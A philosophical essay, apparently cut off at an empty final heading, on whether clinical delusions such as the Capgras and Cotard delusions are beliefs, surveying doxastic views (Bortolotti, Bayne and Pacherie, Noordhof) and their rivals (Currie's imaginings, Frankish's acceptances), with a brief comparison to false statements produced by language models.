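# Are clinical delusions beliefs, and what does the answer imply for false statements by language models?

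## What clinical delusions are and why philosophers dispute that they are beliefs

In psychiatry, a delusion is a conviction that does not change when the person meets evidence against it. Delusions are a leading symptom of schizophrenia and also occur in dementia, epilepsy, mania and severe depression, and after brain injury. Most psychiatrists and psychologists regard them as beliefs, if strange ones. Philosophers call this the doxastic view, from the Greek for belief, and many of them reject it. On non-doxastic views, a delusion is some other state, such as an imagining, that the person or the doctor mistakes for a belief.

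People with Cotard delusion are convinced that they are dead or have no body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) gives the example of a patient known as LU, who told clinicians that she had died about two weeks earlier, around the time she was admitted to hospital in November 2004. In tears, she asked whether the hospital was heaven. When the clinicians asked how she had died, she said she didn't know, but maybe it was from the flu she had come in with. She added that she could no longer kiss her boyfriend because it felt strange, although she knew that he loved her. The same entry includes a 1992 account by a patient with a delusion of persecution. The patient wrote that beings from outer space had taken over the patient's body, carried the patient off to a place of beaches and sunlight, and left an alien behind to play the part. According to the account, they were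 doing the same to other people, none of whom noticed. People with Capgras delusion are convinced that an impostor who looks just like their spouse or a close relative has taken that person's place.

Philosophers write mostly about the Capgras delusion (that a loved one has been replaced by an impostor) and the Cotard delusion (that one is dead), but clinicians see delusions of persecution more often. Coltheart, Langdon and McKay's *Delusional Belief* cites a World Health Organization study of 1,379 people in ten countries who were first contacting a clinical service for signs of schizophrenia. About half had delusions of persecution or of reference (the conviction that unrelated events carry a special message for oneself). Conclusions about Capgras and Cotard may therefore not hold for the typical patient.

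### The official definition and its critics

Most writers quote the definition in the glossary of the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). On this definition, a delusion is a false belief that rests on incorrect inference about external reality, and that the person keeps despite what almost everyone else believes and despite "incontrovertible and obvious proof or evidence to the contrary". The glossary excludes beliefs that other members of the person's culture or subculture ordinarily accept, such as religious faith. A value judgment counts as a delusion only if it is extreme enough to defy credibility.

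Nearly every clause of the definition has drawn an objection. In 2007 the cognitive scientist Max Coltheart raised five questions about it: whether a true belief could be a delusion, whether delusions must be beliefs, whether they must come from inference, whether they must concern external reality, and whether a whole community could share one. The requirement that delusions be false is perhaps the easiest to attack. The psychiatrist Karl Jaspers had already pointed out that a husband's delusion of jealousy is still a delusion if his wife is unfaithful, and that the delusion may even have led to her infidelity. Some delusions also cannot be tested. If a patient says that an invisible agent controls her every move, it is hard to think what evidence would count against her claim.

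The clause about inference fails if a person can form a delusion by taking an experience at face value, without reasoning from it. Someone who feels an outside force moving her arm may do this. Some delusions are also not about external reality, such as patients' claims that they have no internal organs or that somebody else is putting thoughts into their heads. Coltheart and colleagues object less to the clause about culture. They report the view that a bizarre belief with the typical history of a delusion should count as one however many people share it, but they find the religious exemption defensible, partly because without it psychiatry would have to declare most of the world's people ill. They also object that many patients do not sustain their delusions firmly, since their conviction rises and falls and they sometimes disavow the delusion.

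The fifth edition of the manual, DSM-5, keeps the old glossary entry, but its chapter on schizophrenia describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". This description no longer mentions falsity or inference, but it keeps the word "belief".

Clinicians can still identify delusions in practice by looking for a claim that is impossible or makes no sense in its context, resistance to argument, and certainty far stronger than the evidence supports. Robyn Langdon, one of Coltheart's co-authors, once saw a patient with a persecutory delusion. Asked when she had last known that her neighbour meant her harm, the patient described how the neighbour had walked in front of her and jingled her keys provocatively. Neighbours do sometimes plot against people, so the claim was possible, but the jingling was very weak evidence for it. This method sometimes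 fails. Martha Mitchell, the wife of Nixon's attorney general, was at first called delusional when she correctly said there was corruption in the White House.

### One theme or many, and how far a delusion spreads

A monothematic delusion concerns a single topic. A person with Capgras may say nothing odd except about the impostor. Delusions in schizophrenia are often polythematic, meaning that they cover several topics. The German judge Daniel Schreber was convinced that he had the plague, that his brain was softening, and that divine forces were preparing him for a union with God from which a new race of humans would come. The mathematician John Nash said that he would become Emperor of Antarctica and that he was the left foot of God on Earth.

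Delusions also differ in how much they affect the rest of a person's thought and conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a delusion circumscribed if it gives rise to no related beliefs and has no pervasive effect on behaviour, and elaborated if the person forms other beliefs around it. A man who says that a stranger has replaced his wife, but who shows no concern for her and never looks for her, has a circumscribed delusion. A woman who has the same delusion about her husband, and comes to suspect that the impostor means to harm her, has an elaborated one. Monothematic delusions tend to be circumscribed and polythematic ones elaborated, though the woman's Capgras delusion is both monothematic and elaborated. Much of the philosophical dispute depends on which kind of patient a writer has in mind. The man who never searches for his wife is the natural example for anyone who doubts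 that delusions are beliefs, but his case is a poor guide to elaborated delusions like the woman's.

Delusions should also be distinguished from hallucinations and confabulations. A person who hallucinates perceives something that is not there, but need not hold any mistaken belief. Many patients with Lewy body dementia, for example, have vivid visual hallucinations and correctly attribute them to a brain disease. Confabulation is traditionally defined as the falsification of memory, without intent to deceive, by people whose memory is damaged. Its border with delusion is less clear. Coltheart and colleagues note that a confabulation could be described as a delusional belief about one's own past, and writers on delusion also use the word for the implausible reasons patients give when challenged.

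### What counts as a belief

In philosophy, to believe something is just to take it to be true, with no suggestion of faith or doubt. Most beliefs are ordinary and seldom come to mind, such as the belief that one has a head or that there is a mug on the desk. There is no generally accepted definition beyond this, but the entry on delusion in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists two features of belief that most researchers accept: people form and revise beliefs on the basis of evidence, and beliefs, together with the right desires, make people act. Philosophers usually add that a person's beliefs cohere, so that someone who believes it is raining will, when it matters, also believe that the washing on the line is getting wet.

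Theories of belief differ over which of these features are essential. On a functional account, a belief is any state that perception and reasoning typically produce and that, together with desires, produces action. On a dispositional account, to believe something is to be disposed to act and react (and, in more liberal versions, to think and feel) as though it were true, whatever internal mechanism is responsible. If only dispositions count, a delusion can be a belief however strange its origin, but whether it is one depends heavily on how the person then behaves.

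Beliefs are hard to infer from conduct, however, because a belief leads to action only in combination with desires and other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of someone who believes that it will rain, who takes an umbrella only if she also thinks it will keep her dry and wants to stay dry. The same is true of speech, since a Muscovite who in 1937 thought Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason not to say so. If someone does not act as a belief would lead us to expect, we can conclude that she lacks the belief only after ruling out a missing desire, a further belief or a good reason for caution.

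Interpretationism links belief to rationality most closely. On this view, to have a belief is to be well explained and predicted by an interpreter who ascribes it. Much of the background to the dispute over delusions comes from its two best-known defenders, Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett.

Donald Davidson argues in *Mental Events* that we cannot assign beliefs to a person one at a time, because a belief has its content only through its place in a pattern of other beliefs, desires and intentions. Suppose we try to define, in purely behavioural terms, a man's belief that there is life on Mars. His answering "Yes" when asked would show that he believes it only if he understands English, meant to make the sound, and made it as an answer. Each condition we add to the definition is itself mental.

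Davidson then compares ascribing beliefs to measuring length. If one rod is longer than a second and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third. If someone seemed to find three rods that broke this rule, it would be unclear what "longer" meant, because without the rule we could not consistently rank objects by length. Davidson thinks that ascribing beliefs likewise depends on a fair degree of consistency. Crediting people with it is not "mere charity", because without it an interpreter could not even accuse them of error: "too much confusion leaves nothing to be confused about". He speaks of a "constitutive ideal of rationality", meaning that the ideal is part of what makes something a mind with beliefs.

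LU's case shows how this argument might count against a delusion being a belief, and where it falls short. She said that she was dead while answering questions, remembering the flu and worrying about her boyfriend. If a thought's content depends on its connections to other thoughts, it is fair to ask what she meant by "dead", since so few of the usual connections remained. But Davidson's warning is about massive confusion, and LU was not confused about most things. She knew when she had come to the hospital and who loved her. In this form, his argument allows for a false and badly connected belief among ordinary ones. To deny that LU believed she was dead, one must also claim that this particular thought had lost too many of its connections to keep its meaning.

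Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, argues that a believer is a system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively by treating it as a rational agent. To predict what someone will do, we work out what she ought to believe given her situation and what she ought to want, and expect her to act accordingly. We start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downward as needed. A false belief needs a special explanation, usually one in which it arises from true beliefs, as when a man in a bar really does seem to see a snake on the next stool. A stranger once phoned a colleague of Dennett's to settle a bet on whether rabbits are birds. Dennett thinks the stranger could perhaps have believed that they are, but that we would need a bit of a story to accept it.

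The method fails when a person's rationality breaks down. Dennett says that even in mild cases, such as self-deception or apparently contradictory beliefs, interpretation yields no "clear, stable verdicts", and he thinks there is then no fact of the matter about exactly what the person believes. He compares the problem to drawing the wiring diagram of an amplifier that has partly melted. He does not discuss delusions in that passage, but if there is no fact of the matter in cases of self-deception, there would seem to be none about a patient who grieves for her own death while eating a hospital meal. Some later writers have taken up this third possible answer, besides yes and no, to the question of whether delusions are beliefs.

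### Three arguments against counting delusions as beliefs

In *The Causal Role Argument*, Miyazono and Bortolotti (2014) use the name "the argument from causal role" for what they see as the main objection to the doxastic view. The objection is that delusions do not play the causal role that beliefs play. They think it fails. It has three versions, one for each of the features above. In each version, beliefs have the feature, delusions lack it, and so delusions are not beliefs.

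One argument against counting delusions as beliefs is that they often do not fit together with a person's other beliefs, as beliefs do. In a single interview, one woman said that her husband had died four years earlier and been cremated, and also that he was a patient in the same hospital as she was. Clinical evidence can show how often delusions are this isolated, but theories of ordinary belief disagree about whether isolation disqualifies them as beliefs. The entry on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes models on which everyone stores beliefs in separate fragments, so a change in one belief may not affect others, even logically related ones. On these models, it is unremarkable for a person to hold two conflicting beliefs.

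Another version of the argument is that beliefs respond to evidence, while delusions, by definition, seem not to. The argument depends on what "respond" requires. If people must actually revise their beliefs when given good evidence, many religious and political convictions might not count as beliefs either. If they need only the capacity to revise them, a patient who holds on to a delusion may still have that capacity, and one would have to find out whether something is keeping her from using it.

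The last version concerns action. Beliefs guide what people do, yet patients who say they are Napoleon rarely try to contact their troops. This argument depends on how common such inaction is, and on whether these patients lack the belief or only a motive to act on it. The same difficulty arose in the umbrella example.

Each argument relies on a claim about patients and a principle about belief, and either could be wrong. The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti, who defends the doxastic view, mainly disputes the principles, arguing that ordinary beliefs often fail the same tests to a lesser degree. The dispute also matters for treatment. Cognitive behavioural therapy treats a delusion partly by discussing its grounds with the patient, and the case for this therapy looks stronger if delusions are continuous with ordinary beliefs.

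Language models, the programs behind chatbots, also produce fluent false statements, and sometimes repeat them after a user has corrected them. The obvious way to judge whether such a model believes the falsehood is to apply the same three tests: whether the statement fits with the model's other output, whether it changes in response to evidence, and whether it shapes what the model does in other tasks. Older writers on belief credited a thermostat or a chess computer with beliefs only on the most permissive theories. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, language models may count as believers on a wider range of theories, if their capacity to represent the world is complex enough. The comparison with patients is limited, because participants in the main dispute accept that LU had beliefs and disagree about only one of her states, whereas it is an open question whether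 language models have any beliefs at all. Delusions that users develop while talking to chatbots are a separate question, since there the person has the delusion.

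## The view that delusions are irrational beliefs

Most clinicians take it for granted that delusions are beliefs, so philosophers have defended this doxastic view mainly in reply to other philosophers. *In Defence of the Doxastic Conception of Delusions* (Bayne and Pacherie 2005) argues against Gregory Currie, who thinks that a man with Capgras delusion only imagines that his wife is an impostor and mistakes the imagining for a belief. Lisa Bortolotti's book *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2009) answers the more general objection that delusions are too irrational to be beliefs. *In Defence of Modest Doxasticism About Delusions* (Bortolotti 2011) replies to several philosophers' critical commentaries on the book. She calls her position modest because she claims only that it does at least as well as its rivals, and admits that it leaves much about delusions unexplained.

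### Bortolotti's argument from ordinary irrationality

The argument that delusions are too irrational to be beliefs usually rests on interpretationism. If we can ascribe beliefs to people only by assuming that they are broadly rational, a state that breaks the norms of rationality is a poor candidate for belief. *Spinozan Doxasticism About Delusions* (Bongiorno 2021) gives an example. A man tells you that Paula dislikes wine, and his only evidence is that he once saw her drink a glass of punch. Later that day he mentions that she is going to a wine-tasting class and that he has bought three bottles of wine for her dinner party. You would start to wonder whether he really believes that Paula dislikes wine. Delusions are often like this, poorly supported by evidence and at odds with what the person says and does. Bortolotti replies that many ordinary beliefs are irrational in the same ways.

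1. People's superstitions, prejudices, self-deceptions and hypocritical convictions often clash with the rest of what they believe, survive good evidence against them, or fail to affect what they do.
2. These states are beliefs all the same.
3. So a state can break the norms of integration, evidence and action and still be a belief.
4. Delusions break the same norms in roughly the same way, though usually more severely.
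5. So the fact that delusions break these norms does not show that they are not beliefs.

Bortolotti gives familiar examples of irrational beliefs. Some people who accept a scientific picture of the world are also superstitious. A researcher may dismiss evidence against her own theory when she would accept similar evidence against a rival's. People say that sex without a condom can lead to HIV infection and then admit that they don't use condoms. Bortolotti thinks it is a double standard to count these states as beliefs but exclude delusions for being irrational.

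The condom example is less clear than the others, since someone who takes the risk may believe it exists and want something else more. But this does not help Bortolotti's opponents much, because they would then have to allow the same explanation for a patient who does not act on a delusion.

The argument is most open to challenge where it assumes that superstitions, prejudices and the like are beliefs. Tumulty (2012) accepts that many delusions resemble these everyday states, but she suggests that none of them is really a belief. Bortolotti's comparison shows that the two groups belong together, and Tumulty avoids a double standard by putting both outside belief. She argues that we use talk of belief partly to hold one another to norms. If I tell you that you believe something, I expect you to defend it and act on it, and you may try to live up to that. Bortolotti agrees that ascribing beliefs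 has this function, but she thinks it often works with patients too, since some of them reconsider when others challenge them. Another drawback of Tumulty's view is that it implies a great many people do not quite believe things that they sincerely assert and sometimes act on.

Bortolotti rejects the requirement that a state must largely meet the norms of rationality to count as a belief. She asks only that it have some connections with the person's other mental states, be sensitive to evidence, and lead to action in some of the relevant circumstances. If it is the sort of belief that people justify, the person must also be able to offer reasons for it. Being sensitive to evidence requires much less than revising a belief as the evidence warrants. A patient who invents a far-fetched explanation for facts that conflict with a delusion shows some sensitivity, because they have noticed the conflict.

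Bortolotti puts most weight on endorsement, meaning that the person accepts the content as true. Endorsement normally shows in what people assert with conviction, defend with reasons and act on. In thought insertion, patients report thoughts in their minds that they feel belong to someone else, and they may not agree with these thoughts at all, so Bortolotti does not count them as beliefs. She treats delusions that a patient hardly endorses as borderline. She also allows that "half-belief" may be the right term for the delusions of some people with advanced dementia, who have lost too much of their memory to fit a delusion into any account of their lives.

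### Explaining what patients say, feel and do

So far the argument only removes an objection. Imaginings are also badly integrated and unmoved by evidence, so we need a further reason to class delusions as beliefs. The positive case is that ascribing the belief lets us explain and predict what patients do. People with delusions of persecution may move house several times to escape neighbours who they think are spying on them, change city and job, or cut off their families to keep them out of danger. Someone at the cinema who imagines that aliens are chasing him may feel real fear, but the fear fades when the film ends and he does not give up his job over it. A woman who is convinced that President Obama secretly loves her may tell doubtful friends that he noticed her at a demonstration years ago and has been trying to reach her ever since, as we would expect if she believes it.

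The argument also covers some patients whose behaviour at first seems to count against it. In *Delusion and Doxasticism*, Noordhof describes a man with a variant of Capgras delusion who took his wife for an ex-colleague he disliked. He was willing to leave hospital and let her look after him, which is puzzling if he believed this. But when she tried to kiss him, he angrily brandished his walking stick, and he later told his doctor that his wife would not have been happy about another woman kissing him. Another man with Capgras was gentle with the "impostor" and seemed pleased to see her. But he also questioned her about their past, once left the house to look for his real wife, and urged the impostor to come with him to the police to report the disappearance. It is hard to explain why he wanted to go to the police unless he believed that his wife was missing. His gentleness then needs a separate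 explanation, such as the familiar sound of her voice.

Patients also say that they believe their delusions. In *The typology problem and the doxastic approach to delusions*, López-Silva (2016) describes asking a patient whether he really believed that Elvis Presley came to the hospital every morning for a chat. "Of course! I'm not inventing it!" he replied. This is good evidence that patients aren't knowingly making things up. It is weaker evidence against Currie's view that patients mistake imaginings for beliefs, because a patient who had made that mistake would give the same answer.

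### Excuses for beliefs that do not show

Bayne and Pacherie explain the remaining mismatches between patients' delusions and their conduct with a dispositional account of belief, which they take from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. On this account, someone can be disposed to act as though something were true without showing it. If I believe the planning for your surprise party is going well, I still won't say so while you are in the room. Bayne and Pacherie think that patients' failures to act or reason as expected have similar excuses, including strange experiences, disturbed motivation and the fear that doctors will commit them to a psychiatric hospital.

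Tumulty (2011), in *Delusions and Dispositionalism about Belief*, objects that they fail to distinguish two kinds of explanation. An excuse is a reason why a disposition does not show although the person still has it, as with the surprise party. In other cases, the explanation is that the person has lost the disposition. A man who took a vow of silence twenty years ago, for example, may no longer have any inclination to voice his beliefs. Tumulty accepts fear of being committed to a psychiatric hospital as an excuse for a man with Capgras, but only if he also thinks that being locked up would stop him from looking for his wife. Otherwise, a loving husband who thought that someone had kidnapped her would surely take the risk. A general disturbance of emotion or motivation is harder to classify, because it may have removed the disposition altogether. On a dispositional account, the patient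 would then lack part of what it takes to believe. Whether he does is at least partly an empirical question, and the answer may vary from patient to patient.

Noordhof also relies on excuses, but he defines belief more precisely. States other than belief can combine with a desire to produce action. Children pretending to be elephants imagine that their arms are trunks full of water, want to spray another child, and blow. Their imagining motivates them only while the game lasts. They may call a lump of playdough a pie, but they are surprised if somebody tries to eat it. Noordhof proposes that a belief is the state that combines with desires to produce action across the widest range of contexts, though not necessarily all of them. I may believe that a gun is unloaded and still refuse £5 to point it at my head and pull the trigger, because the stakes are so high.

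Noordhof's definition of belief does not mention evidence, so a delusion that resists evidence can still be a belief. He notes that such a state is, if anything, more stable than a belief needs to be. He points out that ordinary beliefs often go on guiding us without evidence, as when we remember that we once established something but forget how. He also complains that Bortolotti's conditions, which require "some" inferential links and "some" effect on behaviour, leave it unclear when we may ascribe a belief and what follows if we do. With his own definition, we can ask whether the delusion guides the person in more contexts than an imagining would.

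That comparison favours the man who went looking for his wife. It is harder to apply to a man who lives contentedly with the supposed impostor and never searches. Noordhof suggests that such a patient keeps the thought isolated because it would upset his whole life, or that other experiences and other people's testimony distract him from its consequences. He even says that a patient who is always in such circumstances need never show the belief in the expected way. Tumulty's objection seems strongest here, because if a state never guides conduct, it is hard to see what evidence could show that it is a suppressed belief and not an idle thought. But Noordhof does not need every delusion to be a belief, since in this chapter he defends what he calls weak doxasticism, on which some delusions may be other states.

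### Believing first and doubting later

Bongiorno thinks these defences don't explain why delusions would be so irrational if they are beliefs. He looks for an explanation in a theory of belief formation that the psychologist Daniel Gilbert named after Spinoza. On the more familiar theory, which Gilbert associates with Descartes, we first consider a claim and then accept it, reject it or suspend judgment. On the Spinozan theory, we believe every claim as soon as we represent it in our minds. Doubting it comes later and takes effort, so people who are tired or distracted may never do it. If this is right, the doxastic view follows, because anyone with a delusion represents its content and therefore believes it.

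The evidence for the theory comes from experiments on distraction. In a 1990 study by Gilbert and colleagues, participants read invented definitions of Hopi words, such as "a twyrin is a doctor", and learned shortly afterwards whether each was true or false. On some trials they also had to respond to a tone. The interruption did not affect their memory that true statements were true, but made them worse at remembering that false ones were false. In a 1993 study, participants read crime reports with the false details in red, and then recommended prison sentences. Half of them had to search for a digit while they read. These distracted readers recommended sentences about twice as long when the false details made the crime look worse as when they made it look milder. The false details had little effect on the other readers. The theory remains disputed. Bongiorno reports that Nadarevic and Erdfelder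 (2019) got very different results from experiments similar to Gilbert's, and he asks only what would follow for delusions if the theory were true.

On this view, resistance to evidence is less surprising, because rejecting a thought takes mental resources that patients may lack. Bongiorno cites studies in which people with persecutory delusions are slow to name the ink colour of threatening words, such as "spy". A woman known as JK, who had both Cotard and Capgras delusions, was slow with words about death and duplicates until she recovered. These results show that such words capture patients' attention, but they fall short of showing that a lack of mental resources stops patients from rejecting their delusions, particularly as a delusion can last for years and the distraction in Gilbert's experiments lasted moments.

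Even if the Spinozan theory is true, it may apply too widely. A doctor who listens to a man with Capgras delusion also represents the thought that the man's wife is an impostor, so on this theory the doctor believes it too, if only briefly. The patient differs in that he goes on believing it. Currie could also reply that the patient has a belief in this thin sense but that his imagining produces the symptoms. Spinozans disagree with Bortolotti, who treats endorsement as central to belief. They think belief is automatic and people may hold many beliefs they would never endorse, so they would count an inserted thought as a belief even when the patient disowns it, but Bortolotti would not.

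### Whether this notion of belief is too loose

All these accounts weaken the usual conditions on belief, and critics wonder whether the word "belief" is still informative. *A new defence of doxasticism about delusions* (Clutton, 2018) is an extreme example. It drops the conditions on rationality and behaviour entirely and ties belief to conscious judgment. Noordhof thinks this goes too far, because someone who feels convinced that the bridge under her feet is about to collapse should at least become anxious and walk faster.

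Bayne (2010), in *Delusions as Doxastic States*, suspects that without an agreed account of what beliefs must do, supporters and opponents of the doxastic view may only be disagreeing about how to use the word "belief". He had defended that view with Pacherie five years earlier. Both sides agree that delusions behave differently from ordinary beliefs, but they disagree about whether the difference is large enough to exclude them. The philosopher Marga Reimer had suggested that delusions may be unusual beliefs in the way that penguins are unusual birds. Bayne replies that an opponent will compare them to whales, which look like fish but are mammals. Porcher, in *The doxastic status of delusion and the limits of folk psychology* (2018), argues that neither the doxastic view nor its rivals help to explain delusions. He thinks researchers should describe the processes that produce delusions and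 keep the word "belief" for settings where people cannot avoid it, such as therapy and the courts.

Bortolotti can answer part of this. Her notion of belief is loose, but it excludes inserted thoughts, delusional moods and ordinary imaginings, and it leads us to expect that a frightened patient will change her locks or her job. She accepts that psychology may one day replace the concept, and compares belief to Cinderella, who may never have existed although some girls live lives like hers. She asks what vocabulary we should use until then. Our current judgments about patients' responsibility, treatment and rights depend partly on whether they believe what they say.

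Bayne offers another reason to care about the answer. On a normative conception, believing something means committing oneself to its truth, and that commitment carries over from one situation to the next. It is inconsistent for a patient to eat her food if she believes that the nurses are poisoning it, but not if she is only imagining the poison. The norms of belief would apply to her if she believes it, though Bayne does not mean that anyone should reproach her. But he doubts that this makes the question easier to answer. Some delusions may involve such a commitment and others may not, the same patient may change from one occasion to another, and sometimes there may be no fact of the matter.

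Porcher is right that the doxastic view leaves almost entirely open why people have delusions. Bortolotti would not deny this. She deliberately says little about causes, because she thinks that a state's effects on thought and conduct matter at least as much as its causes to what kind of state it is, and that what begins as an imagining might become a belief.

### When a difference of degree becomes one of kind

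Bortolotti grants that delusions are usually more irrational than other beliefs, or irrational in more respects, and her argument depends on this being only a difference of degree. But enough differences of degree can change what we call a thing. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *Mad Belief?*, argues that a state with none of the causes and effects typical of belief could not be a belief. If a belief loses these features one at a time, at some point it will stop being a clear case of belief, although no single loss makes a difference in kind. Schwitzgebel compares belief to tallness. If a man is five foot eleven, it is often better to give his height than to insist that he is or isn't tall. If being a belief is like that, Bortolotti has to show both that superstitions have the same faults as delusions and that delusions do not have them to too great a degree.

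Her best reply is that a belief remains a belief however irrational it is, as long as the person still endorses it. A man who moves house three times to escape imaginary spies is far more irrational than someone who avoids walking under ladders, but he is also more plainly a believer, since he has acted on the idea so drastically. In cases like his, the fact that delusions are irrational "to a greater extent" does not weaken her argument.

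Endorsement raises the same difficulty because it also comes in degrees. People show it through the reasons they give and how they act, and these criteria are close to the norms that Bortolotti set aside. The woman who says that the nurses are poisoning her but eats their food endorses her delusion less fully than the man who moves house. Bortolotti still counts her as a believer, partly because people who must judge a patient's autonomy need a yes or a no. That is a reason to draw a line, but it does not establish which side she is on. Describing what she says and does may be more informative than classifying her as a believer or a non-believer.

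If ordinary beliefs have the same faults as delusions, we still need to explain what makes delusions an illness. *What makes delusions pathological* (2017), a blog post on Bortolotti's account, points out that superstitions and persecutory delusions tend to break all three norms, yet we still want to distinguish them. It suggests looking at how emotion and the sense of what is relevant affect how people form beliefs. Murphy (2012), in *The Folk Epistemology of Delusions*, agrees with Bortolotti that her opponents set the standard for belief too high, but suspects that we call a belief a delusion when we cannot explain it in everyday psychological terms. Bortolotti replies that this does not fit common delusions of jealousy and persecution, which can be so mundane that doctors need other symptoms to diagnose them. She thinks delusions differ from other irrational beliefs in how badly the person's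 life and well-being suffer.

The book chapter *Delusion and Rationality* argues that delusions are beliefs, but abnormally irrational ones, which violate norms on evidence and on how a person's attitudes should fit together. Someone who finds the comparison with superstition too mild can therefore reject her answer and still hold the doxastic view that patients believe their delusions.

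## The views that delusions are imaginings, acceptances, empty speech or half-beliefs

Philosophers who deny that delusions are beliefs have to explain why a woman would insist that she is dead, or that an impostor is living in her house, if she doesn't believe it. Their proposals include the views that delusions are imaginings, policies of treating something as true, words without meaning, or states that are only partly belief. In *Delusion and Non-Doxasticism*, Noordhof distinguishes a strong claim, that no delusion is a belief, from a weak one, that some delusions are not. The weak claim is far easier to defend, because someone who holds it can agree that a man who keeps moving house to escape imaginary spies believes in the spies, and still deny that a woman who lives contentedly with a man she calls an impostor believes that he is one.

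### Imaginings mistaken for beliefs

Gregory Currie, who developed his view partly with Jon Jureidini and Ian Ravenscroft, thinks a delusion has two levels. Suppose a woman says that an impostor has replaced her husband. At the lower level, she imagines this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011), a person can imagine something without considering it to be the case. At the higher level, she mistakes this imagining for a belief, and so has a false belief about her own mind. Currie attributes her mistake to a failure of self-monitoring. We normally have some sense that we are producing our own imaginings, but she lacks that sense here, so the thought seems to come from the world. The thought often arises in response to a strange experience, such as seeing her husband's face without the usual feeling of familiarity.

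This would explain why patients tolerate contradictions. Someone watching a film about aliens draws conclusions within the story, such as that the hero should stay out of the cellar, while her ordinary beliefs stay in the background. It does not bother her that they conflict with the film. If the woman is only imagining that her husband is an impostor, she can still treat him as her husband. Her resistance to evidence is also less puzzling, since people do not usually give up an imagining because the facts are against it. Currie and Ravenscroft say that if someone claimed to have found a kind of belief that we need not reconcile with our other beliefs, we should reply that he is talking about something other than belief.

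One objection to the view that delusions are imaginings is that many delusions bring lasting conviction, distress or action, which imaginings normally do not. Bortolotti gives the example of people with delusions of persecution who give up jobs and families. In *What are delusions?*, López-Silva, Núñez de Prado-Gordillo and Fernández-Castro add that many patients offer reasons for their delusions and try to convince other people.

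Philip Gerrans, who holds a view related to Currie's, replies that we act on imaginings more often than we think. A mother whose teenager is late home may phone his friends, pace the house and drive around the suburb. Gerrans thinks that she does not believe anyone has kidnapped him, and is acting out an imagined scene to relieve her anxiety. But she probably does believe that something may have happened to him, and that could be enough to send her out in the car. She also stops when he walks in, whereas a patient with a persecutory delusion may keep up his precautions for years, however often he is reassured.

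Currie has more trouble explaining the person's belief that she believes the delusion. Levy argues in *Imagination and delusion* that someone who thinks she believes something thereby tends to believe it, and Noordhof agrees. If I believe that I believe that an impostor has replaced my wife, I should be worried about her, and puzzled if I find that I am not. Currie concedes that such a person is likely to end up believing the delusion itself.

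Noordhof also thinks that the higher level undoes Currie's explanation of contradictions. If the woman also believes that the man is her husband, then as far as she can tell she has two contradictory beliefs, because she doesn't know that one of them is an imagining. She should be as troubled as anyone else would be. If something distracts her from the conflict, distraction would explain equally well how she could hold two contradictory beliefs, and the imagining would be unnecessary. This seems to me the most serious objection to Currie, because it removes the main reason for preferring his view.

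Levy also has evidence that imaginings turn into beliefs. People who say they can "channel" spirits often seem to begin by pretending, and their handbooks tell novices to stop asking whether they are producing the voices themselves. Levy also cites Paul Ingram, whose daughters accused him of abuse after a member of their church said that God had told her of it. Ingram denied the accusation at first, but his pastor encouraged him to imagine what might have happened, and he came to "remember" it. He eventually confessed even to taking part in Satanic sacrifices, and went to prison. If healthy people come to believe what they imagine so easily, Currie has to explain why patients do not.

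Gerrans answers that patients cannot check the thought. The delusion takes up so much of their attention that they have too few mental resources left to test it against what else they know, so they neither accept nor reject it. Levy finds it odd that this makes patients, in one respect, more rational than the rest of us, who believe such things without testing them. Bayne and Pacherie also objected that a person who cannot tell her imaginings from her beliefs should make the mistake more widely, but many patients seem to make it about only one topic.

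Lynn Stephens and George Graham keep Currie's two levels but allow the lower state to be almost anything, including a belief, a hunch or an empty form of words. On their account, people are deluded when they identify with the state, cling to it despite strong considerations against it, and lack insight into how it harms them. Noordhof tests this on a man who has the thought that worms are eating his bones. Persistently imagining this is not very bad, but if he takes it to be true, it becomes a source of distress and something he must tell people whatever they think of him.

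### Acceptances

For Keith Frankish, accepting a claim means adopting a policy of treating it as true in one's reasoning. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she prepares his defence, whatever she thinks in private. Acceptances belong to the upper level of Frankish's two-level theory of mind, which consists of conscious policies of using certain claims as premises. The lower level consists of desires and degrees of confidence, many of them unconscious. An ordinary firm belief is an unrestricted acceptance, which we rely on whenever it is relevant. Frankish suggests that a delusion may be a more restricted acceptance, though he leaves room for some delusions to be beliefs.

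A man with Capgras delusion may tell everyone that his wife is an impostor but go on living with her. Frankish can say that the man wants to act on the premise that she is an impostor, but has stronger desires to keep his home and avoid a breach with the rest of his family. Defenders of the doxastic view can say something very similar, but they have to treat his inaction as a lapse that needs an excuse. If he has only a restricted policy of acting on the premise, his inaction is not a lapse, just as the lawyer does nothing odd if she declines to lend her client money.

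It is harder to see why a patient would adopt the policy at all. Some cases have an obvious motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman, FD, who could not move her left arm after a stroke and needed a wheelchair to get about, but who said she could walk and clap her hands. She presumably wanted to be well. But few people want to be dead, or to have lost a husband or wife. Frankish says we should look for the answer in the patient's motives, which Noordhof calls a promissory note. Noordhof thinks the natural reason for relying on such a premise so widely is that one takes it to be true, in which case it is a belief.

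Frankish's account also makes some behaviour harder to explain. If a man phones the police to report that an impostor has replaced his wife, we would ordinarily say he phones because he thinks she is missing. On Frankish's account, if the delusion is not a belief, he phones because he is confident, usually without being aware of it, that reasoning from the premise that she has been replaced will lead him to do something desirable.

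Richard Dub tries to answer the objection about motive by appealing to feelings. A man with Capgras has a feeling of unfamiliarity when he looks at his wife, and he experiences it as evidence. Dub thinks such feelings work as alarms that make us act as if something were true without waiting to adjust all our other beliefs, which is useful in an emergency. He thinks phobias work this way too.

This explains why a person might accept something that he does not want to be true. But Noordhof points out that a feeling of unfamiliarity would explain why a man says that his wife seems strange, but not why he says that she is an impostor. The comparison with phobias is also awkward. Phobias can strongly affect what people do, so if delusions are like phobias, their failure to guide action is no longer a reason to deny that they are beliefs. Dub even holds that a patient who comes to believe the delusion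 is no longer deluded, which excludes the people who seem most deluded. Noordhof prefers a more modest version that applies to patients who cannot get rid of a thought, but do not take it to be true because they see that it conflicts with what they perceive and what others tell them.

### Empty speech and altered experience

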